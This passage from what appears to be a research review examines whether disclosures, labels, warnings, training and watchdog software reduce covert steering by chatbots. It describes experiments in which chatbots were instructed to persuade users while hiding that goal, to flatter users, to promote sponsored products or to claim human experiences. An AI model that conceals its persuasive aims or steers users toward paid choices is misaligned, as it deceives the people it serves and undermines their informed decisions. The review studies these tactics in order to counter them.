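The intent disclosure cut the shift roughly in half. It also raised persuasion knowledge, measured with questions such as whether the chatbot had tried to influence the participant's opinion, by 0.71 points compared with the AI label alone. People who saw the disclosure argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice, so the smaller shift wasn't because they left early.

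Attitudes still moved 6.3 points among people who had just read that the chatbot was trying to change their minds. Some of them had forgotten the disclosure by the end of the survey, or had never taken it in. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that, if the disclosure affected only the people who could recall it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points. Those people would still have moved four or five points, if they would otherwise have moved as far as everyone else. The remaining shift may be reasonable, since a fact can be a good reason to change one's mind whoever presents it.

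People recalled the AI label more often than the intent disclosure, but they also falsely recalled it more often. Of those who saw no notice, 29.5% recalled an AI label, while only 1.4% of those who saw just the AI label recalled an intent disclosure. Treating these false memories as false alarms gives a d′ of about 2.6 for the AI label and 3.0 for the intent disclosure, so people's memory of the intent disclosure was, if anything, slightly more reliable. AI labels may now be so common that people assume they saw one.

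### How far the result reaches

The disclosure revealed the chatbot's goal, its methods and its instructions to conceal the goal, so the experiment can't show which of these reduced persuasion. The instruction to conceal the goal may have mattered a lot, because it makes the operator look dishonest. An operator that had to publish its instructions would probably delete that one first, and a notice that disclosed the goal without it might reduce persuasion less.

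Participants also had to keep the card on their screen for at least ten seconds, whereas most people dismiss notices in apps much faster. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect to weaken as users get used to such notices. They chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and tested only one model with one strategy. The reduction appeared for all 60 policies, but the statistical method makes such consistency more likely because it pulls the estimate for each policy towards the overall average. Participants who had just read that a chatbot would try to change their opinion may also have been reluctant to admit that it succeeded, so some of the difference could be in what they reported rather than in what they thought.

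People who saw no notice were also somewhat suspicious, averaging about 4.6 out of 7 on persuasion knowledge. The researchers had presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. A chatbot that seems to be neutrally helping with a diet arouses less suspicion, so its users would learn more from an intent disclosure. But shoppers in the chatbot bookshop who saw labels and an intent disclosure chose promoted books almost as often as those who saw neither.

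The experiment had no neutral chatbot as a control, but three chats with the intent disclosure came close to providing one by accident. In these, the model declined to campaign and offered a neutral comparison instead, which made the disclosure wrong. Three chats are far too few to analyze, but a larger group would show whether people respond to the disclosure or to what the chatbot writes.

Outside an experiment, an intent disclosure depends on the operator being honest, even though honesty hurts the campaign. Participants who saw the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label had no such effect. A campaign that fully discloses its intent loses half its persuasive effect and some of its reputation. Its rivals can avoid both losses by writing a vaguer notice or none, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures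 to be binding and open to audit.

### Sponsorship labels and the position of an advertisement

A sponsorship label reveals less than a disclosure of intent, and its effect depends partly on where the advertisement appears. In LLMAdBench, Ai and colleagues had people compare the same advertisement at different points in an answer, with and without a label. In one example, a user asks about the advantages of the Booking app, and the answer includes a sentence promoting its competitor Expedia.

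The researchers used a statistical model to turn people's choices between pairs into a score for each position. The four scores for a question add up to 1, and the ratio of two scores gives the odds of people picking one position over the other, excluding ties.

| Position of the advertisement | Easier to notice, unlabeled | Easier to notice, labeled | Preferred overall, unlabeled | Preferred overall, labeled |
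|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.802 | 0.605 | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Late in the answer | 0.017 | 0.105 | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.136 | 0.091 | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Without a label, people judged an advertisement before the answer easier to notice than one late in the answer by odds of about 47 to 1. With a label, the odds fell to about 6 to 1. The label probably made advertisements inside the text easier to spot, which means it helps most where an advertisement would otherwise blend in. Because the scores are relative, the advertisement at the front could instead have become less visible, but that is much less plausible.

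People's ratings were a poor guide to honest placement. When the advertisement had no label, they rated the late position as the most trustworthy and least manipulative, although the advertisement was hardest to notice there. A company that placed unlabeled advertisements according to what users say feels right would therefore put them where users are least likely to see them.

When advertisements were labeled, people preferred them after the answer and also said they would be most likely to click them there. The preferred position for unlabeled advertisements was not the one that would draw the most clicks. Labeling therefore removes one conflict between users and advertisers, which supports the format OpenAI chose for ChatGPT, a labeled advertisement below the answer. But of the four positions, labeled advertisements had the lowest visibility score after the answer, so some users will probably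 overlook the label too.

The judges knew to look for an advertisement, while someone looking for a calorie target may not look at the top of a reply at all. The judges were students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China. The paper gives their number as 12 in one place and about 30 in another, so the 18,000 judgments represent the tastes of a small group.

### When human advisers admit a conflict of interest

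Doctors, brokers and auditors have had to disclose conflicts of interest for much longer than chatbots have. Experiments with human advisers give reason to worry about disclosure, because it can change the advice as well as how people receive it.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of the coins in six jars. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, reports the experiment in full. The 147 participants were either guessers, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, or advisers, who could examine the jars closely. Guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guesser was accurate, but others earned more when the guess was too high. For some of these advisers, a note in large print under the advice revealed how they were paid.

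| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict gave advice about $3 above their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict went about $7 above. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect guessers who know about the conflict to discount the advice. Or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Guessers departed further from the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

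The harm to guessers is less clear than the table suggests. The drop in their earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice could push a guess closer to the truth. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess among those who knew about the conflict was $18.14. Their individual guesses were nevertheless less accurate than those of guessers who didn't know, apparently because people varied so much in how they adjusted for the conflict.

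A follow-up by the same researchers, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), replaced the jars with four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. The 261 participants had more information than in the jar study, and each guesser kept the same adviser throughout. The prices advisers suggested averaged about $204,000 without a conflict of interest, $236,000 with a hidden one and $255,000 with a disclosed one. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that guessers again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

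Sunita Sah repeated the house experiment in 2019 and confirmed that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. She found little or no support for the effects on the people they advised, such as less accurate estimates, although disclosure did leave those people financially worse off in the combined data from her experiment and the original.

Disclosing advisers' interests doesn't always make their advice more biased. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosure. In one of the 2011 experiments, some advisers toned down their advice after disclosure because they feared that obvious exaggeration would put people off, though more advisers exaggerated further.

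Professional norms may determine whether disclosure makes advisers more or less biased. In a series of studies, Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are skeptical of such favorable results, arguing that disclosure helped in experiments where bad advice was plainly a lie, such as an answer outside a range the adviser knew to be correct. Real advisers can usually justify their advice as reasonable, both to themselves and to others. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the distinction matters for chatbots because they can steer users entirely through reasonable advice.

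### Advice that becomes harder to refuse

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they trust less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. Almost everyone in a pilot test preferred the prizes for die A, but advisers with a conflict of interest got their own roll only if the chooser picked die B. The chooser decided while the adviser watched.

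When the adviser recommended die B, 53% of choosers followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. These percentages come from only 76 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about saying no, perhaps because a disclosure can sound like a request for a favor once both sides know what the adviser stands to gain.

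When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people may also worry that turning down the advice would suggest they think the adviser is corrupt. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports this effect in four experiments, most of which used imagined medical visits.

In other settings, disclosure makes people trust the adviser more. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers saw bloggers who disclosed a conflict as more expert and were more persuaded by them. The effect was weaker when readers thought about the disclosure. Someone reading quickly may assume that a company wouldn't pay a blogger who knew nothing. Sah's review *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) describes both this effect and the social pressure in the dice experiment. The two effects need different remedies, because privacy relieves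 the pressure but doesn't correct a mistaken belief in the adviser's expertise.

People may take a disclosure as a sign of honesty even when the adviser had no choice about making it. Telling them that the disclosure was required might reduce this unwarranted trust. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted conflicted advice more when advisers also had to reveal that the law required the disclosure. A chatbot's label could easily include the same explanation, though nobody seems to have tested this.

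### Whether a chatbot's notice would backfire

The social pressure is the least likely of these problems to carry over to chatbots. It fell when choosers could decide in private, when they could change their minds later, and when somebody other than the adviser made the disclosure. Chatbot users usually have all three advantages, at least if the notice appears on the screen around the chat and doesn't come from the chatbot itself. They can also ignore a recommendation without offending anyone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit this, since their disclosure made people less compliant. A disclosure might work less well if the chatbot itself said, in a friendly voice, "I earn a commission if you choose this one."

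Exaggeration by the adviser is a more serious risk, and it can happen without the chatbot feeling guilt or relief. The people who write its instructions might feel entitled to push harder once a notice is in place. A company that adjusts its chatbot to maximize sales could also unintentionally produce stronger sales talk, because weaker talk no longer works on users who have read the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot identical in all groups, which was the right way to isolate the effect of the notice on people, but their figure of 6.3 points therefore doesn't account for how an operator might respond.

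Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can make biased advice worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition might also restrain chatbot operators, but their reputations suffer only if users find out which advice was bad, and a satisfied user of the twelve-dollar app never does.

Users who know that a source wants to steer them may still be unable to correct for it. In an experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. Their answers still followed the suggested figures, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

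These warnings stated the person's intent more directly than most real notices would, yet they had no detectable effect. In the policy experiment, participants could answer the chatbot's arguments with their own, and many did. The students had only a number they couldn't assess. Someone who is choosing a calorie app and has never heard of any other is in a position closer to the students'. The notice gives them a reason to discount the recommendation but doesn't offer an alternative.

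A second source of advice can help people discount conflicted advice, but only under certain conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received only conflicted advice took it almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. People gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. This seemed to work only when they knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. A chatbot could meet the first and third conditions by showing a sponsored recommendation next to an unsponsored one, with both labeled. The second condition is harder to meet because well-designed steering isn't clearly biased.

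### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably attentive person. This is an identity disclosure, the kind of notice for which the evidence of no effect on persuasion is clearest. The rule may still protect people from an AI that passes for a human, but that is a different problem from steering by a chatbot that users already know is an AI.

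The EU has a more demanding law for political advertising, Regulation 2024/900. Advertisers must label political advertisements and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to target people, they must also explain the main criteria and logic behind the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they see it as a better model than Article 50 because it requires disclosure of who is trying to influence people and how.

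Their experiment supports this only in part. The regulation requires the disclosure to name a sponsor. The disclosure they tested left that out and instead revealed the chatbot's goal and instructions, which the regulation doesn't require. Naming a sponsor could make people more wary if they distrust the organization and less wary if they like it. Lawmakers could better decide which information to require if an experiment varied the sponsor's name and the chatbot's instructions separately.

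In the United States, the main rule against disguised advertising is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive commercial practices and long predates chatbots. In 2015, the commission issued a policy statement on advertising that looks like other content. An advertisement can be deceptive because its format misleads people about its source, even if its claims about the product are true. This principle would naturally apply to the models that recommended expensive flights without mentioning the sponsorship. But the rule covers commerce, so it offers little protection against a chatbot that pushes a political opinion.

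Companies satisfy the American rule mainly with a clear sponsorship label. Clearer labels help more people recognize advertising in news and search, and LLMAdBench suggests that a label makes an advertisement inside a chatbot's answer easier to spot. There is much less evidence that labels change what people choose. The same limitation applies to labels under EU consumer law, which also prohibits passing off paid promotion as editorial content.

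None of these laws requires operators to publish the instructions they give their chatbots, although that kind of notice has the best evidence of reducing influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose disclosing intent in addition to the AI label. An inspector could audit this disclosure fairly easily when the steering comes from written instructions, by comparing the notice with the system prompt. Auditing would be much harder when a company has trained the model to favor certain products, or lets advertisers' bids shift the probability of each word, because there may be no instruction to quote.

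## Warnings and training before the conversation

A general warning is a message before the conversation that people can instruct chatbots to persuade. It leaves open whether this chatbot has such instructions. Unlike an intent disclosure, it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. A school or a regulator could issue one without knowing anything about the chatbot.

Orchinik and Rand tested such a warning in their September 2026 paper, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their 3,208 American participants gave an opinion on a political topic, exchanged at least three messages with a chatbot that tried to change it, and then answered again. Some first read a short text explaining that language models make honest mistakes but can also have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize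 one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The measure of influence combined four opinion questions with a choice of whether a $100 donation should go to a nonprofit that opposes gentrification or one that favors zoning reform. The warning reduced the shift towards the chatbot's side by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

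Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%, but this figure depends partly on how the results are pooled. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and type of appeal, then pooled the percentages. When they pooled raw points instead, the reduction was 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. This comparison is crude, however, because opinions moved much further on some topics than on others.

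The design could also make the percentage too low. The chatbot usually argued against a person's first answer, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice. No warning can prevent that drift, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than the percentage indicates.

A third group in the second experiment read the general warning plus a sentence stating which side the chatbot would argue. This reduced the shift by 3.5 points, about as much as the general warning alone. The margins of error are several points wide, so naming the side may still help a little, but participants would have learned the chatbot's side from its first reply. Someone buying a calorie app would learn much more from a warning that named the product the chatbot was promoting.

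The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 2.4 points.

The experiments do not show that warned people can tell steered replies from neutral ones. Every participant talked to a persuading chatbot, so resisting it always counted as a success. The data therefore can't distinguish people who got better at spotting one-sided arguments from people who stopped believing the chatbot. The steady trust ratings don't rule out the second possibility, because a person can think well of AI in general and still reject an honest answer just after reading about manipulation.

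### Warnings about an honest chatbot

A warning can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation, under instructions to be as persuasive as possible without deceiving them.

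A quarter of the participants saw no message beforehand. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also received details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

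The partisan warnings about one-sided information used only facts and genuine photographs. Even so, they made both Republicans and Democrats more likely to think that the same chatbot was biased against them.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% |
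| Partisan warning with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% of those who read no message gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning. If the economists are right, the warnings left people less well informed, though Orchinik and Rand would have counted the same resistance to changing their minds as protection.

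The stronger warning also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reduced people's willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20. Orchinik and Rand found a different result on trust, perhaps because a message about one company's politics gives people a more lasting reason for distrust than a message about what chatbots can do.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment comes closest in this research to measuring the harm of a false alarm, but its chatbot wasn't neutral, since it had instructions to persuade. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot that really favored one party, so it can't show whether warned people would resist a partisan chatbot more than a truthful one.

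### A warning about flattery

People may find it harder to use a warning when the chatbot sides with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. Nobody stood to gain from a particular answer, so this is only a borderline case of self-interested steering.

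One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The first stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third included both statements and added that such validation had been found to harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two labels about flattery lowered trust, perceived objectivity and interest in using the chatbot again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people felt just as understood and cared for. These labels did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to apologize and repair the relationship.

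The contrast between perceptions and influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The flattery labels lowered people's conviction that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the statistically significant 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 would matter, and the margins of error for conviction reach about 0.2. So the labels may have had a small effect on influence that the experiment could not detect.

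The experiment also had no non-flattering chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much influence the flattery had that labels could remove. Earlier experiments had found that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

### Why warnings work in some experiments and fail in others

The conflicting results come from AI systems that did quite different things. The table also includes two experiments from earlier sections, one on warnings about a writing assistant and one on disclosing intent.

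| Experiment | What the AI did | What people read | Influence compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued, usually against the user's view | Chatbots can be prompted to persuade | About half as much |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | This chatbot has instructions to persuade you | About half as much |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued against the user's view | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 23% to 28% less |
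| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested text for the user's essay | The writing assistant is biased | No reduction found |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreed with the user | The chatbot may validate you when you are wrong | No clear reduction |

Warnings seem to work better when the AI openly disagrees with the user. Someone who has read that chatbots may manipulate people can connect that warning to a chatbot's argument against their view on the minimum wage, and argue back. When a chatbot flatters a user by taking their side in a personal conflict, the user would have to argue for the other person to resist it. A writing assistant gives the user no argument to answer, and the user is busy working its suggestions into their own essay.

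Transcripts support part of this explanation. People wrote more and argued more after DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning, and the intent disclosure also made people disagree more openly. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the messages probably caused the extra arguing. Whether the arguing caused the resistance is less certain, since people who are harder to convince will also argue more. None of these experiments tested the explanation properly, which would require giving the same warning to people facing an opposing chatbot and to people facing an agreeable one.

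Timing doesn't explain well which warnings work. A single message before the conversation worked in Orchinik and Rand's study, while a banner that stayed on screen did little against flattery. In the writing experiments, warnings before and after the task both failed. Timing may still matter within a conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard messages that interrupted another task than the same messages at a quieter moment.

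DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the wording more directly. Their even-handed message, which presented bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, reduced persuasion significantly less than their partisan messages did. This fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding that people become suspicious when they think of a motive. But the partisan messages also appealed to party loyalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the motive. Orchinik and Rand's text mentioned both motives and honest mistakes, and they didn't test the two separately.

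The outcomes measured also differ. An opinion about zoning can move several points in a few minutes, whereas people may have held their view of their own behavior in a quarrel for months. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three other reasons for their result, none of which they tested. Flattery may work by making people feel cared for, which fits the finding that people who saw the labels felt just as cared for as those who didn't. People may also think a general warning applies to everyone but them, or the label may give them false confidence that they understand the chatbot.

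Some of the conflict may also be due to chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, and Ibrahim and colleagues can't rule out an effect nearly that large on people's conviction that they were right.

If warnings depend on users seeing the chatbot as an opponent, they will help less with shopping than with politics, because a chatbot that recommends an app isn't contradicting the user. The notices in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop made little difference to people's choices, which is consistent with this.

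### Training people to recognize targeted advertising

Training can show people what to look for, rather than only warning them that something may be wrong. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) trained people to recognize advertisements tailored to their own personality. They showed 284 British women ten advertisements for beauty products, half aimed at extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and half at introverts. Each woman had to decide which ones targeted people like her.

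Some of the women had just filled in an eight-item questionnaire about extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. They classified 90% of the advertisements correctly, compared with 64% for women who had filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

Suspicion alone can't explain this gain, because a woman who thought every advertisement targeted her would have scored 50%. If the women were equally ready to answer yes and no, the scores correspond to a rise in d′, a measure of sensitivity, from about 0.7 to 2.6. The researchers also found an improvement on a measure that doesn't depend on how readily people answer yes.

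A second experiment, with 544 women, tested which part of the training mattered. Those who only read a description of extraversion scored 72%, about the same as the 70% of those who read an unrelated description. Those who also filled in the questionnaire, without receiving a result, scored 83%, compared with 67% for the unrelated questionnaire. So the women had to think about how extraverted they were themselves, because a description of the trait that advertisers were targeting wasn't enough.

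The task was easier than noticing steering in everyday life. The women knew that every advertisement targeted some personality type, and they took the test immediately after the training. They could also compare the advertisements with their own personality. A chatbot user can similarly compare a recommendation with their own needs, but that won't tell them which app the chatbot would have recommended without payment.

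Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured only detection. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) measured influence in three studies with a total of 1,767 people, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Each person rated 15 real political advertisements from Facebook. Ten matched their personality, and five of those came with a pop-up warning that the text appeared to be tailored to them.

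On a five-point scale, people rated the matching advertisements as 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others. The pop-up lowered ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points, and only the largest of the three reductions was statistically significant. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the pop-up had practically no effect, because the results fell within 0.126 points of zero. But by that standard, a pop-up could remove more than half of the advantage of tailoring and still count as having no effect.

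Their estimates imply that the pop-up removed between an eighth and a little over a third of the advantage. The true figure could be higher, because the same people rated advertisements with and without pop-ups, and the pop-ups may have made them warier of both kinds. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of influence. Someone might take the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suits them, as the researchers suggest, and rate it highly for that reason.

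### Forewarning in the news

Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (*How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, 2022) tested ways to help readers detect slant in news articles, where there is usually no brand to spot. They gave each of 985 Americans one slanted article about abortion or gun laws. Some participants first read a warning about biased coverage, with an example of one-sided language. Some saw highlighted phrases in the article and could move the cursor over them to see explanations such as "subjective term". Others saw the source's position on a left-right scale after reading.

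The warning and the highlighted phrases each made people rate the article as more biased, but the warning explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings and the highlighted phrases only about 2.5%. The left-right scale had no significant effect on these ratings, though it helped people tell liberal articles from conservative ones. Readers saw less bias in articles that agreed with their politics, and none of the aids reduced this tendency.

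None of the aids clearly affected readers' attitudes to abortion or gun laws. This doesn't show that the aids fail to protect people, because the slant of the articles had no significant effect on attitudes either, so there was little influence to reduce.

All four articles were slanted, so the ratings can't distinguish better detection from general suspicion. Spinde and colleagues acknowledge that the warning and highlighting might not have led people to rate fair articles as less biased.

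### Inoculation and false alarms

Psychological inoculation combines a warning with practice. People learn how misleading arguments work from a weakened example, then try to resist real ones. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. In one application, researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million people short videos on tactics such as emotional language and scapegoating.

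Researchers disagree about whether this training makes people better at telling reliable posts from unreliable ones or just more suspicious of all posts. The dispute began with Bad News, a game in which players spread misinformation on a simulated social network. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that the game made players more likely to call any tweet false but barely changed their ability to tell true tweets from false ones. A re-analysis of five earlier experiments had found the same.

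Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, then re-analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable content. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that these researchers are proponents of inoculation and used their own experiments. Still, their analysis covers far more people than the critical studies, so it is reasonable to conclude that such training can improve this ability, though Bad News may be one of the weaker examples.

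*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped participants recognize it. The training didn't help them tell true information from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

The benefits also shrink in more realistic settings. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports that training reduced people's engagement with emotionally manipulative posts only when every post in an artificial feed was manipulative in this way. The training no longer had this effect when the researchers used real tweets. Steering in a chatbot conversation resembles the real feed, because it may be mixed into replies that are mostly useful.

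Which tactic the training covers also matters. Training on emotional language might help shoppers notice the bookshop chatbot's superlatives, but not its flat descriptions and mild caveats.

### How long training lasts

Most studies test people right after training. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* reviewed 42 studies, 35 of which relied only or mainly on immediate measurements. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for about a month, in five experiments with 11,759 participants. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The last column is for people who received a reminder after eight or nine days.

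| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate misinformation | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The video is the most relevant to detection. Maertens and colleagues measured its effect by how well people distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones, so people couldn't do well just by suspecting every post. The table's results for the game cover only how reliable people thought misleading posts were. The text experiment measured people's beliefs about how much climate scientists agree.

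Memory of the training predicted its lasting effect better than motivation to resist misinformation did. For the video, a reminder of how to spot emotional language preserved more of the effect (0.44) than one that only stressed the danger of misinformation (0.26).

These results suggest that the effect of a one-time lesson about chatbots would also fade. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so it is unknown whether their warning would still work a week later. An app could repeat the warning before every conversation, but people might then stop reading it.

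### Training for chatbot users

The most direct attempt to train chatbot users is the 15-minute tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Users play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose between acceptable replies to earn a reward. Along the way, they see how models can use credibility, emotion and personal details to persuade.

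The researchers tested it with 274 Americans, about half of whom watched a video on the history of AI instead. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third helped people book hotels while promoting "Featured" ones. Participants knew they wouldn't have to pay real money.

The tutorial lowered a chatbot's odds of success by 42%. The evidence is fairly weak, as the margin of error runs from a 1% reduction to a 66% reduction. Success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity, so the tutorial may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because there was no follow-up.

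Fan and colleagues nevertheless see signs that people became more discerning. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that had no cause. This is weak evidence because the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused.

People who had done the tutorial rated the hotel-booking chatbot as more truthful than people who hadn't (6.17 out of 7, compared with 5.31). Fan and colleagues regard the higher rating as a good sign because they classed this chatbot as ethical. But it was promoting certain hotels, and by their count, biased information was its most common tactic. Fewer people chose one of those hotels after the tutorial, so the tutorial may have reduced the chatbot's influence without helping people detect the steering.

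People rated their own AI literacy higher after the tutorial, but neither these ratings nor their trust in AI explained why they were harder to persuade. The self-ratings may reflect confidence more than skill.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need to experience AI failures for themselves because being told about them isn't enough. The targeted-advertising experiments give this some support, since describing the trait that advertisers were targeting had no effect by itself. People could practise detecting steering by comparing a steered and a neutral reply to the same question, then learning which was which. Seeing pairs of replies helped at least one participant in Shi and colleagues' interviews. To find out whether the skill carries over, researchers would have to test people several weeks later on single replies, some of them neutral.

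## Software that points out steering to the user

Users have to remember a warning or a lesson while they are busy with something else. Separate software could do part of that work by reading the conversation and alerting them when a reply seems to promote something or manipulate them. In the calorie example, a browser extension might show a note beside the recommendation: "This reply names one paid app and no alternatives." Unlike a sponsorship label or an intent disclosure, such an alert doesn't depend on the honesty of the company that runs the chatbot.

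### A watchdog beside the chat

In August 2026, researchers based mainly at the MIT Media Lab published *AI Watchdog*, an experiment with an animated dog that sits beside the chat window. The dog barks when a separate AI model classifies a reply as manipulative. The alert names the suspected tactic and asks the user a question about the exchange but doesn't tell them what to decide.

The 150 American participants used a chatbot built on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of its 28 replies contained a scripted tactic: flattery, favoring a brand, claiming human experiences, bringing up a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraging something harmful. Favoring a brand comes closest to self-interested steering. In the Paris task, the chatbot warmly praised one real hotel and described its rival in one plain sentence, although the rival was cheaper and had better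 Google ratings.

Some participants had no help. Others read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these groups also did a writing exercise. The remaining two groups had software that alerted them to steering. One group could dismiss the alerts, while the other had to type a reply before continuing. Everyone could click a flag on any message they found manipulative.

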